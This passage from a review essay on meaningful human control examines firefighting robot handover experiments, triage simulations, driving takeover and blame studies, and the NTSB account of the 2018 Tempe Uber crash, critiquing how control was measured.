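| Meaningful human control | 79.45 | 65.55 |

The researchers got these figures by ranking all the scores on each measure from lowest to highest and averaging the ranks for each robot. For control there were 144 scores, two from each participant, so both robots would have averaged 72.5 if the choice of robot had made no difference. Chance alone would rarely produce any of the four differences.

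Ranks show which robot tended to score higher but not by how much, and on the original scales the gaps look modest. Moral trust, which covered words such as "ethical" and "sincere", averaged 5.81 out of 7 for the less autonomous robot and 5.44 for the other. The average control scores were 50.58 and 46.90 per cent. The researchers found no difference in how reliable and capable participants rated the two robots.

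Only 38 participants (52.78 per cent) noticed any difference between the robots, although one handed over almost four times as many decisions as the other. Of those 38, 22 preferred the less autonomous robot, 11 preferred the more autonomous one and five had no preference. Verhagen and colleagues cite this preference as a sign that people want to be more involved, but 22 people are less than a third of all participants. The results for trust and agreement are better evidence because they include the people who noticed no difference.

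For a fire brigade, operators' failure to notice the difference may matter more than their preference. If many operators cannot tell a robot that keeps 29 per cent of decisions from one that keeps 81 per cent, they are unlikely to realise that somebody has set a threshold too high. The brigade would have to check the robot's records instead of waiting for operators to complain.

### Taking decisions back

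Operators are supposed to take back any sensitive decision that the robot wrongly keeps. The more autonomous robot kept decisions with predicted sensitivities of up to 5.0, well above the reference value of 4.2. By the researchers' own standard, participants should have taken back all the decisions between those two values, but they took back only about 27 per cent, and individuals varied greatly in how often they did so.

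That standard may be too strict, because all the missed decisions were fairly close to 4.2. Some participants may have considered a decision and concluded that the robot could make it. In interviews with 22 participants, those who had not intervened mostly said that the robots seemed competent, predictable and ethical. But when an operator does not intervene, a brigade cannot tell whether the operator agreed with the robot or was not paying attention, so it should not rely on the override to make up for a high threshold.

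The kind of message affected how often participants intervened. Those who saw possible consequences left fewer of the robot's allocations unchanged (mean rank 59.02) than those who saw feature contributions (78.14) or only the basic message (80.34). The difference came mainly from participants taking decisions themselves.

With the more autonomous robot, participants who saw consequences took decisions back more often when the predicted sensitivity was above 4.1. The other two groups intervened at about the same rate regardless of sensitivity. This suggests that a list of consequences helped people identify the decisions that most needed a human, while a breakdown of the score did not. A breakdown shows why a decision was rated sensitive, but not that a victim may die while the robot puts out a fire.

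The evidence for this is fairly thin. The association between which of the three kinds of message people saw and how they responded was only 0.086, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The pattern by sensitivity comes from groups of about 25 decisions, some as small as 12. The interviews fit the explanation, since five people who had seen consequences said they took decisions back for reasons of human control and responsibility, and nobody who had seen only the basic message gave that reason. But these numbers are too small to show how common the motive was.

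Verhagen and colleagues recommend that robots explain consequences, but the messages had no detectable effect on the overall control score. They may also have made the work harder. Operational control, which covers matters such as time pressure, was the weakest part of the score in 24 per cent of cases among participants who saw consequences, compared with about 16 per cent in each of the other groups. The case for explaining consequences therefore depends on the extra interventions, and a brigade would still have to find out whether its officers could cope with them.

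### Scoring control by its weakest part

The control score has five components, which the researchers converted to a common scale from 0 to 1:

- *a*, operational control: seven statements about matters such as time pressure, discomfort and keeping an overview;
- *b*, involvement: a quiz about the fire and how to respond to it;
- *c*, understanding of the robot: a quiz about what the robot had done and how it allocated decisions;
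- *d*, interaction: how often the participant responded correctly to the robot's allocations;
- *e*, understanding of responsibility: two ratings, of how responsible the participant and the robot were for bad outcomes.

The lowest component sets the final score, C:

C = min(*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e*)

This is the cascade approach that Verhagen and colleagues had earlier discussed with experts. Unlike an average, it does not let strengths elsewhere hide a serious weakness, such as having no time to act.

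The drawback is that the result depends heavily on whichever component people find hardest. Understanding of the robot was the lowest component in 39.46 per cent of cases. Operational control and involvement were each lowest in 19.05 per cent, understanding of responsibility in 12.24 per cent and interaction in 10.20 per cent.

In each mission, participants answered eight multiple-choice questions about the robot, four at each of two pauses, with four options per question. Some questions tested whether they knew why the robot handed over a decision. Others asked which victim the robot had found in a particular office. Someone could easily forget which victim it was and still understand the robot well enough to supervise it, so the quiz, which was the component that most often determined the control score, was partly a memory test. Each question was worth 12.5 percentage points of this component,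 while the average difference in control between the two robots was less than 4 points.

Taking the minimum can also hide large differences elsewhere. The table shows invented scores for one operator who works with both robots.

| Component | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Operational control | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Involvement | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Understanding of the robot | 0.50 | 0.50 |
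| Interaction | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Understanding of responsibility | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Lowest score | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.72 | 0.66 |

This operator responds far better to the less autonomous robot's allocations but feels more pressure with that robot. Neither difference affects the final score, because the operator does equally badly in the quiz about each robot. Averaging the five scores would show a difference, but would also let good quiz results make up for a failure to intervene. A brigade would learn most from the five separate scores.

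Taking the minimum also lowers the final score, because every component contains some error, and the more components there are, the more likely one is to be low by chance. If an operator's true level were 0.6 on all five, the final score would usually be below 0.6. An average control score of about 50 per cent therefore does not mean that people were half in control of the robots.

A more serious problem is that the interaction component followed different rules for the two robots. Participants lost marks if they failed to take back a decision scoring 4.2 or higher from the more autonomous robot. They could not make this mistake with the less autonomous robot, because it handed over every decision scoring above 3.5.

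Suppose a mission contains ten decisions with a sensitivity of 4.5 and ten with a sensitivity of 2, and the participant accepts every allocation. The less autonomous robot hands over the ten more sensitive decisions and keeps the others, so all 20 responses are correct and the interaction score is 100 per cent. The more autonomous robot keeps all 20, so the participant fails to take over the ten more sensitive decisions and scores 50 per cent for the same behaviour.

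The rule is defensible if the aim is to judge the whole arrangement, because a person makes the ten sensitive decisions with the less autonomous robot. But then the higher score partly reflects how the researchers designed the robots, and does not show that participants became better at exercising control. Interaction was the lowest component in 18.92 per cent of cases with the more autonomous robot and 1.37 per cent with the less autonomous one, so the difference in rules probably contributed to the result.

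Verhagen and colleagues expect that changing the reference value from 4.2 would make little difference, because the value affects only the interaction component. However, that component determined nearly a fifth of the scores for the more autonomous robot. Recalculating the scores with several reference values would show whether the less autonomous robot keeps its small advantage. The results for moral trust and agreement also favour the less autonomous robot, and they do not depend on any of these scoring rules.

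### Triage with health-care professionals

Triage means deciding which patients get which care when there isn't enough for everyone. A 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues simulated a hospital in a pandemic. Patients arrived quickly, and a participant playing the doctor had to send each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. Patients who waited too long for a decision became sicker. The participants were seven health-care professionals, who rated the realism of the task at about 76 out of 100.

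Each professional first triaged 16 patients alone and then worked with a computer program in three ways. In the advisory design, the program gave statistics and a recommendation, and the professional decided. In the divided design, the program took some patients and left the rest to the professional, who could change the division. In the autonomous design, the program triaged everyone according to values the professional stated beforehand, and the professional could only watch.

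The researchers asked the professionals to think aloud as they worked, then interviewed them. This method can reveal reasons that a questionnaire would miss, but a sample of seven is too small to show how common those reasons are. All seven also tried the designs in the same order, so practice or tiredness may have influenced their opinions of the later ones.

The professionals felt most in control with the advisory design, and five of them ranked it first. Yet many said that when a recommendation differed from their own view, they took it as a sign to change their decision. The researchers had based the advice on the choices of ten people who were not experts, but these professionals assumed that it represented what doctors in general would do. One remarked that "all those other doctors probably know best".

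This is a good reason not to treat a feeling of control as proof of control. The professionals had the final say over every patient and felt they were using it, even while advice from laypeople was changing their minds. The study did not show how many decisions changed or whether the changes made matters worse. But it supports the concern that a recommendation can turn what looks like a full handover into a partial one, even when an expert receives it.

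The divided design is closer to pre-emptive handover. If two patients had the same priority score and only one bed was left, the program passed both to the professional. The professionals liked being able to overrule the program, and some found they had more time for their own patients. However, five found it hard to keep an overview, because each bed the program filled left one fewer for their own patients, so they felt they had to watch the program's patients as well.

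A fire brigade could have the same problem. If a robot uses the only safe route to bring out one victim, an officer deciding about another victim has fewer options, even if the robot hands over that second decision in full. The message to the officer would have to include what the robot's routine decisions had already used up.

With the autonomous design, none of the professionals felt that stating their values beforehand gave them control. Some recognised that the program was following those values, but they felt less responsible for the patients than in the other designs. Those who felt the most time pressure also had little motivation to supervise. This matters for prior control because a person who feels no responsibility for a machine's decisions has less reason to check whether its instructions still suit the circumstances.

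The professionals also made little use of the program's explanations. They found the text too long to read while patients were waiting, and one said that reading a single explanation meant missing the decisions about three other patients. In interviews afterwards, all of them still said that explanations were useful. Several asked for pictures instead of text, which may be one reason the visual lists of consequences in the firefighting experiment had some effect.

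### A larger triage study with three measures

In *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming* (2025), Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues tested ways of measuring control in a similar simulated hospital, with three intensive care beds and six ward beds for 16 patients. The researchers ran the experiment in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared they would soon have to turn patients away. The 21 participants had no medical background. They worked alone first and then tried the three designs in random order.

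The researchers divided control into three parts. Subjective control is how much people feel in control and how content they are with the team's decisions. Normative control is the ability to make the team follow the official guidelines, which the researchers estimated by counting the decisions that an experienced ambulance nurse considered acceptable. Moral control is the ability to make the team follow one's own values. To measure it, the researchers scored each decision +1 if it matched what the participant had said beforehand, −1 if it went against it, and 0 if it did neither.

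Participants' sense of control did not differ detectably between the designs. They generally felt in control and fairly content, even when the program triaged everyone. The paper's abstract suggests that people could exercise more control with the advisory and divided designs, but only the other measures could support that conclusion. The health-care professionals in the earlier study had described clear differences in how much control they felt. Professionals may be more aware of what they are giving up, or interviews may reveal differences that a short questionnaire misses.

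Normative control varied more. Overall, 54 per cent of decisions complied with the guidelines. The divided design did best, followed by the advisory design, and both did better than working alone. The autonomous design was not detectably better than working alone. More patients also survived under the advisory and divided designs, according to a simple health model that the researchers did not claim was medically valid.

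Participants complied with the guidelines less often in the advisory design, where they made every decision, than in the divided design, where the program took some of the patients. This suggests that making more of the decisions does not always give people more control. Dividing the patients may have left participants more time for the ones they kept. But compliance is only indirect evidence of control, as van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge.

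The measure may also penalise good judgement. The nurse assessed each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a severely ill but otherwise fit patient arrives early, a participant might choose the ward to save an intensive care bed for someone worse off. That may be the best choice for the patients as a group, but the measure would count it as a violation. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants reasoned this way but could not check this with their data.

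The attempt to measure moral control failed. Average scores were close to zero in every design, and the researchers blamed how they had asked about values. Participants answered a few short questions about whether age, gender, family and profession should affect priority. People who have never faced such a choice may not give considered answers to such brief questions.

An example from the study shows what the program did with the answers. A participant says that older patients, women, married people and care workers should have priority. Two patients arrive with equally serious symptoms and equally low fitness. The first is a single male librarian aged 28, and the second is a married female nurse aged 62. The program starts both at 2 points for their symptoms and adjusts the scores according to their fitness and the participant's answers:

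- librarian: 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so he goes home;
- nurse: 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, so she goes to the ward if it has a bed.

A few questions answered in advance cannot show whether the participant would endorse this result or be appalled by it. In the autonomous design, the program applied these values itself, so a working measure should have produced a positive score, but the average was −0.14. Either the measure did not capture people's values or the instructions had too little effect on the program's decisions.

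The study by van den Bosch and colleagues supports the conclusion that a short questionnaire is a poor way to exercise prior control. It does not support their broader conclusion that prior control adds little to meaningful human control, because participants could not rehearse the program's decisions, find the cases that troubled them and revise their instructions before the patients arrived. Devitt's advance control directive would require that kind of preparation, which neither triage study tested.

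### When a lighter burden is a bad sign

Participants in the larger triage study felt a lower moral load when the program worked alone than in any other condition, including the one where they worked without it. Moral load here means the effort of considering and applying moral principles. Relieving people of that effort seems helpful, especially for officers who may have to live with having left a victim behind.

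The researchers measured moral load with four statements, one of which was "I felt responsible for the well-being of the patients". A lower load may therefore mean that people felt less responsible, as the professionals had said in their interviews. Participants also liked the autonomous design least, and several told the experimenter that they felt less involved. Meaningful human control requires someone to accept responsibility for what the machine does, so the lower load here is more worrying than reassuring.

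Verhagen and colleagues used nearly the same four statements in the firefighting experiment, but counted them as part of operational control. Participants rated whether they had felt uncomfortable with their decisions and whether they had made decisions they would not want to make in real life. The researchers probably treated agreement as a sign of less control. If so, an officer who found a rescue decision agonising would score lower than one who left it to the robot.

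Scoring workload and moral discomfort together may have counted against the less autonomous robot. Operational control was the lowest component in 26.03 per cent of cases with that robot and in 12.16 per cent with the more autonomous one. Some of the difference probably reflects a real problem, because operational control also covers time pressure and loss of overview. The rest may only show that people felt the seriousness of the decisions they had received. Future studies should score the two separately, since a brigade ought to reduce overload but cannot make a grave decision comfortable.

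### How often, how completely and how early

The two robots in the firefighting experiment differed in how often they handed over decisions. Both always handed over the whole decision, and neither recommended an option. The results therefore give some support to a lower threshold for handover, but they do not show that full handover is better than partial handover, because the experiment did not test partial handover.

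The experiments also don't show that people want to make every decision. Verhagen and colleagues tested only two thresholds, and they suspect participants would dislike a robot that left almost every decision to them. The best level of autonomy could be anywhere between those of the two robots, or slightly below that of the less autonomous one.

The triage studies varied how much of the work the program did, but they compared whole designs and did not test each feature separately. The design that divided the work between the program and the participant included some handovers during the task. In the larger study, the program passed patients with similar priority scores to the participant and alerted the participant when a shortage of beds forced it to choose a lower level of care. But participants were also responsible for other patients throughout and could change the division of work, so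 the benefits of this design may have come from the handovers, the lighter workload or the power to overrule the program.

*Don't blame me* (2026) is more directly relevant to full handover. It compared people overseeing a system whose support tool left them one, two, four or six actions to choose from. The number of actions affected how much moral responsibility participants assigned to the overseer and to the system. People with one action made better decisions than people with more.

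That result is awkward for defenders of full handover, because it suggests that a machine can improve decisions by narrowing the choice. But someone given only one action has very little to decide. Whether the gain in accuracy is worth the loss of choice depends on the decision. If only one action is safe, a short list may spare the overseer from searching through unsafe ones. But if each action puts different people at risk, as when an officer must weigh a victim's safety against the crew's, removing options settles part of the moral question before the officer decides.

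None of the firefighting or triage comparisons isolated the effect of an early handover. The firefighting robots announced a decision when the situation arose, and no group of participants received the same decision earlier than another. Each simulated minute lasted six seconds, so if a building would stand for another 30 simulated minutes, the participant had at most three real minutes. The advantage of hearing about a victim early is therefore still an inference from what people need in order to decide.

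A direct test would give all participants the same sensitive decisions. One group would receive only facts and probabilities from the robot, while another would also receive its recommendation. Within each group, the message would arrive early for some people and late for others. Participants would then explain their decisions to an assessor who did not know which messages they had seen. Researchers could compare the quality of those explanations, as well as the number of people saved, to find out whether full, early handover leaves people better able to answer for their decisions.

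### Stakes, participants and workload

The simulations removed some of what makes these decisions difficult. In the firefighting game, the crew always turned back if the participant sent them into overly dangerous conditions, so a reckless order could not kill them. Participants could still lose victims, but the central conflict between saving a victim and protecting the firefighters was weaker than in a real fire. The game also had guidelines that identified the right choice in many situations, so some supposedly moral decisions were closer to applying a rule.

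Van den Bosch and colleagues tried to make the simulated patients more vivid with computer-generated faces and short life stories. Several participants found some decisions oppressive, and a few worried afterwards that they had done the wrong thing. Public anxiety about the pandemic probably made the task more absorbing. But nobody in these studies had to explain a decision to a bereaved family or a court. Researchers measured whether people felt responsible, which may be quite different from how they would behave if they expected to be held to account.

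The choice of participants limits the results further. Verhagen and colleagues recruited theirs from their university and personal contacts, and 51 of the 72 were between 25 and 34 years old. They did not test serving fire officers, who might recognise a dangerous room sooner and trust the robot less. Officers might also find the less autonomous robot irritating if it handed over decisions they considered routine. The 21 participants in the larger triage study had to learn the basics of triage while learning to work with the program, so they may have valued its help more than a doctor would.

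Most of the results also come from short sessions. A participant who has worked with a robot for 15 minutes has had little time to become bored, lose skills or get used to accepting its allocations. An officer who supervises the same robot for years may intervene even less often than the participants did. But practice could also help, since an experienced operator would follow the messages with less effort. Verhagen and colleagues expect that training would ease the pressure that came with the less autonomous robot, but they did not test this.

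Workload may limit full handover more than any other factor these studies examined. In the firefighting experiment, time pressure and loss of overview were more frequent weaknesses when the robot handed over more decisions, even though each person supervised only one robot. In the hospital, professionals struggled to follow one program's decisions while making their own. Van der Waa and colleagues found that these professionals wanted to make as many decisions as possible even when they were overloaded. An operator's wish for more involvement is therefore a poor guide to where a brigade should set the handover threshold, particularly if one officer will supervise several robots.

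## Driving studies: shared control, switched control and blame

Researchers studying automated driving have directly compared partial and complete transfers of control, which the firefighting and triage experiments did not do. They have also measured how quickly people can take back control and asked whom the public blames after a crash.

In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation both apply force to the steering wheel, and the wheel's position determines where the car goes. The driver feels the automation's force and can follow or resist it. In traded control, the driver and the automation take turns steering.

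Each arrangement has a known weakness. With traded control, a driver who has had nothing to do may stop paying attention and then suddenly get the whole task back. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Transitioning back from sae-l3 autonomy comparing traded and shared control* that earlier studies concluded drivers need a transition period after the switch before they can control the car steadily. Shared control keeps the driver's hands busy, but a driver who relies on the system's push may be unprepared when it stops or goes the wrong way. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) cites evidence that shared steering is much safer than full automation when the automation fails without warning.

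### An overtaking experiment

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two modes in a driving simulator. Their 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the student and research community at Delft University of Technology. Each wore a virtual reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled at a fixed 50 kilometres per hour on a two-lane country road, and participants could steer but not brake. The traffic ahead was slower, so they repeatedly had to overtake despite oncoming vehicles.

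After one manual drive, each participant completed four drives in each mode, in random order. Once in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist as if it had not detected them, and would have hit them if the driver had done nothing. The researchers had warned participants that the system might cause collisions and that they would have to intervene. In the traded mode, a light turn of the wheel gave the driver complete authority. The automation gradually resumed steering once the driver had applied no force for more than a second.

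The researchers recorded how participants drove and asked them after each drive to rate statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" from 1 to 10. They had predicted how driving behaviour would differ, but their comparison of the ratings was exploratory, so it can suggest differences but not confirm them.

| Measure | Result | Type of analysis |
|---|---|---|
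| Reaction time when the automation failed | Shorter with shared control | Planned |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer with shared control | Planned |
| Greatest force the driver used | Lower with shared control | Planned |
| Number of interventions | Higher with shared control | Planned |
| Conflict between the driver's and the automation's steering | No detectable difference | Planned |
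| Feeling of sufficient control | Higher with shared control | Exploratory |
| Feeling of responsibility | No detectable difference | Exploratory |

Shared control therefore did better on several measures of behaviour, and probably felt better too. However, the researchers identified the driver's response differently in the two modes. With shared control, they counted a reaction or an intervention when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's. With traded control, they counted one when authority switched. Some of the difference in those two measures may come from these definitions. Time to collision does not depend on them, and it also favoured shared control, though by a smaller margin.

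Participants' feelings were a poor guide to their performance. George and colleagues expected people who reacted quickly to feel more in control, but people who reacted slowly felt more in control instead. This may be because a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which the driver notices more. The study confirmed only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour: drivers felt that the car understood them better when its steering conflicted less with theirs. The car actually followed a fixed path and did not adapt to anyone, so a manufacturer could apparently make drivers feel understood just by adjusting the steering.

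Participants felt highly responsible under both shared and traded control, perhaps because the researchers had told them they were. But one participant commented that they felt less responsible when shared control forced the wheel in a certain direction, and another felt less responsible when traded control left them with nothing to do.

The system in this experiment never asked anyone to take over, so participants in the traded mode had to notice the danger themselves and take control. A firefighting officer is in a similar position when the robot wrongly keeps a sensitive decision. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on a passive supervisor to use an override. It provides little evidence about machines that hand over a decision with plenty of notice, so it doesn't show that partial handover is better than full handover.

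The automation was also designed to be wrong at every critical moment, so resisting it was always the right response. George and colleagues point out that automation may do better than the driver in other situations, such as emergency braking or detecting a vehicle in a blind spot. Making the machine easy to overrule could do harm in those situations.

### How much warning people need

Most research on warning times concerns conditionally automated cars, whose drivers may read or watch videos until the car asks them to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on these requests. It defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first conscious input, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover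 time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

People need longer to take back control in complicated situations. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Some drivers need much longer than the average, so a system designed around the average would give them too little time.

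Drivers can touch the controls before they understand the situation. Researchers commonly give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, in which a car at 120 kilometres per hour travels about 230 metres. Most drivers touch the controls well within that time, but Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers given seven seconds' warning still had low awareness of their surroundings. The average takeover time is therefore only a minimum for how long drivers take to regain awareness.

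Liang and colleagues propose dividing the warning, or time budget, into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer allows for errors in predicting the driver's takeover time and relieves time pressure. Recommended time budgets in the compared experiments ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. The average budget consisted of 2.65 seconds of takeover time and a 6.00-second buffer, so drivers needed most of the warning time after they had begun to respond.

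Some cars give drivers far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real vehicles that left their lane when they reached the limits of their steering systems. On average, one issued its takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. A driver who relied on the request would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

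A longer warning helps only up to a point. Drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it, which could be dangerous. The best length also depends on the person and what they were doing. One study tried warnings of up to 60 seconds and judged 10 seconds acceptable, but older people in another study preferred 45 seconds over 15. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* used a simulated car that let people sleep on the way and gave them 30 seconds to take over.

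For a fire brigade, these figures cover only the first stage of a handover, in which the officer notices the message and turns away from other work. A driver who sees an obstacle usually knows that the car must avoid it, but an officer who fully understands the fire still has to decide whether the victim's chances justify the danger to the crew. The robot must therefore hand over early enough for the officer to understand the situation and deliberate, with some margin for error, before the last moment at which a crew could safely enter.

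Suppose the crew must enter within ten minutes, and officers in training usually take one minute to absorb the message and three to decide. If the robot hands over the decision with four minutes left, a typical officer has just enough time and a slow one has too little. Handing it over with seven minutes left would add three minutes, but the driving studies can't show whether that is the right margin. Their buffers were two to three times the takeover time, but drivers use part of the buffer to steer or brake, and nobody has shown that deliberation needs the same proportion. A brigade would have to time its own officers and plan for the slower ones.

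The content of the message also affects how quickly people respond. *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* summarises earlier findings that drivers take over faster if the car tells them what to do, and become more aware of the situation if it tells them more about the hazard. Telling a driver to brake is usually harmless, but telling an officer to keep the crew out would make the handover partial, because the instruction would be a recommendation. A robot that leaves the decision to the officer can still describe the hazard in detail, but the officer may respond more slowly than if given an instruction.

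### Whom people blame

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied how people divide blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. Participants read short descriptions of a crash that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver, who monitored the first and could override it. Either driver could be a person or a machine.

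The descriptions covered two kinds of mistake. In a bad intervention, the main driver is on a safe course until the second driver swerves into a pedestrian. In a missed intervention, the main driver heads towards a pedestrian and the second driver fails to correct the course, so both are at fault. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was, and how much each had caused the death, on scales of up to 100. Because the two ratings followed the same pattern, the researchers combined them.

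The table gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 participants in the United States.

| Arrangement | Mistake | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person drives, machine can override | Machine intervenes badly | 19 | 84 |
| Person drives, machine can override | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 78 | 53 |
| Machine drives, person can override | Person intervenes badly | 87 | 16 |
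| Machine drives, person can override | Both fail to avoid the pedestrian | 73 | 57 |

When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. When both drivers made a mistake, participants blamed the person more, regardless of who was the main driver. They rated people and machines as equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable does not explain the difference.

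A second study, with 779 participants, included cars with only one driver. A person or a machine driving alone received a rating of 76 for failing to avoid the pedestrian. When the two shared control, the person's rating fell only to between 70 and 73, while the rating for the machine or its manufacturer fell to between 49 and 60. Sharing control therefore reduced blame for the machine and its manufacturer much more than for the person.

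People are not always lenient towards machines. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) compared automated vehicles with human drivers who made mistakes. Participants took the difficulty of the situation into account but blamed the automated vehicles more. The reduction in blame that Awad and colleagues found seems to depend on a person also having made a mistake.

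If a firefighting robot wrongly keeps a rescue decision and the officer fails to take it back, both have made a mistake, as in a missed intervention. If people judge the case as they judge car crashes, they will blame the officer more than the robot or its makers. Officers who seldom use their override, like the participants in the firefighting experiment, could therefore still get most of the blame.

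### Whom people ought to blame

These ratings describe what people think, but they do not show that the blame is fair. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) examined the difference by asking participants about the driver's ability as well as responsibility. Each of the 250 participants, all licensed drivers, read one story about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time. The car then encountered an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so, and the car crashed.

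The driver was paying full attention in some versions and in others was looking for a podcast, reading the news, or daydreaming about dinner or a holiday. Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware and less able to avoid the crash. But they did not hold drivers less responsible when they thought those drivers were less able to act, and they did not shift blame to the manufacturer. They rated the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower than the driver's on a 100-point scale.

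Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable because responsibility should not exceed ability, and supervising automation makes it harder to stay alert. On this view, some of the responsibility should move to the manufacturer.

Many participants justified their ratings by saying that the driver chose to use the car, knew it might fail and had agreed to supervise it. This is a good reason to blame the driver who read the news, because that driver's inability to respond resulted from a free choice, as a drunk driver's does. It is a much weaker reason to blame the driver whose mind wandered, because nobody decides to daydream and long periods of supervision make it more likely. Yet participants blamed both drivers about equally.

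Evidence on takeover times helps us assign blame fairly. If a car gives its driver only half a second to respond, the manufacturer should answer for the late handover. The driver may still share the blame if they had promised to watch the road and could have seen the danger without a takeover request. But promising to stay alert for hours does not make a person able to do so, and a manufacturer that relies on the promise is well placed to know this.

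Awad and colleagues warn that the public's readiness to blame drivers may make juries too lenient towards manufacturers when the driver and the car are both at fault, which would leave manufacturers with less reason to improve their designs. They suggest that national safety regulation may therefore be needed.

Blame may hide a responsibility gap, which is a danger for meaningful human control. After a failed rescue, the public may readily blame the officer, and the brigade may conclude that its system of accountability works, even though public blame doesn't show that the officer was in a position to decide.

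### From steering to moral decisions

The driving experiments involve actions that take seconds and usually have an obvious aim. Drivers in the simulator had to work out how to avoid hitting a motorcyclist, not whether the motorcyclist deserved to live. George and colleagues argue that their simulator is more realistic than the firefighting game because drivers act continuously instead of choosing between a few buttons. That is an advantage for studying steering, but deciding whether to send a crew into a building is a choice between a few options, as it is in the game.

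Shared control may still be useful in the work leading up to the decision. It probably helped drivers because they were already involved when the automation failed. A brigade could keep an officer involved in routine work, for example by having her choose which floor the robot searches next, and still leave the whole rescue decision to her. She would then know something about the building when the message arrived. The brigade would have to check that the extra work didn't leave her too busy to deliberate.

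The findings on blame may not carry over fully either. In their third study, Awad and colleagues gave 973 participants moral dilemmas in which the car could hit either one pedestrian or five. When the person and the machine both failed to choose the course that would kill fewer people, participants gave them similar ratings, between 36 and 42, and the tendency to blame the person more was no longer detectable. This may partly be because refusing to sacrifice one person for five is not obviously a mistake. An officer who makes a hard choice between a victim and a crew might likewise receive less blame than a driver who fails to brake.

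Medical triage is closer to the firefighting case. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference abstract, reports two experiments in which 780 participants read about an artificial intelligence system that wrongly gave a patient low priority, leading to the patient's death. Participants held the nurse about equally responsible whether the nurse had to authorise each decision or only supervised and could intervene. Their ratings of the nurse changed greatly only when the nurse had no part in the decision.

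The second experiment varied whether the system was described as meeting the tracking and tracing conditions. When it did not meet them, participants held the hospital's technical staff and board more responsible, but there was no detectable difference in how responsible they held the nurse. People can evidently recognise faults higher up in an organisation without excusing the person closest to the patient. However, the participants were judging a misclassification, not a considered choice between two patients, so the experiments don't show how people would judge an officer after a full handover.

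A direct test of early handover for moral decisions could borrow methods from driving research. In *Your Interface, Your Control* (2025), researchers gave 37 drivers 4, 8 or 12 seconds' warning to take over and monitored their awareness with an eye tracker and a headset that recorded brain activity. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), researchers asked drivers after a takeover how much more or less time they would have liked. A similar experiment with fire officers would give them minutes of warning instead of seconds.

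## Deployed systems: late handovers and nominal approval

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence about late handovers comes from crash investigations, which can compare a machine's records with what the person in charge was doing. The most detailed investigation is of the death of Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018, when a test car struck her as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental self-driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed.

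### The Tempe crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras. The timeline below comes from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down |
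| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | The system again classifies her as an unknown object, now partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
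| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and recognises an emergency |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever her classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was walking towards the car's lane. Uber had not designed the system to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although it trained its safety drivers for this.

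When the system recognised the emergency, it held back its brakes for one second. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the system could check the hazard or the driver could take over, but the car alerted the driver only when the delay ended. Even then, the system planned to slow the car gradually, because Uber had ruled out emergency braking that would soften a collision without preventing it.

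The handover failed because the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late to give Vasquez any usable control. But the late alert doesn't explain why her supervision failed, because she didn't have to wait for it before responding. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond, and could probably have avoided the crash or reduced its force. Vasquez had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip.

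The same trip included a handover that worked. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later, although the programme was already streaming. She was supervising badly but could evidently still respond to a clear request to take over.

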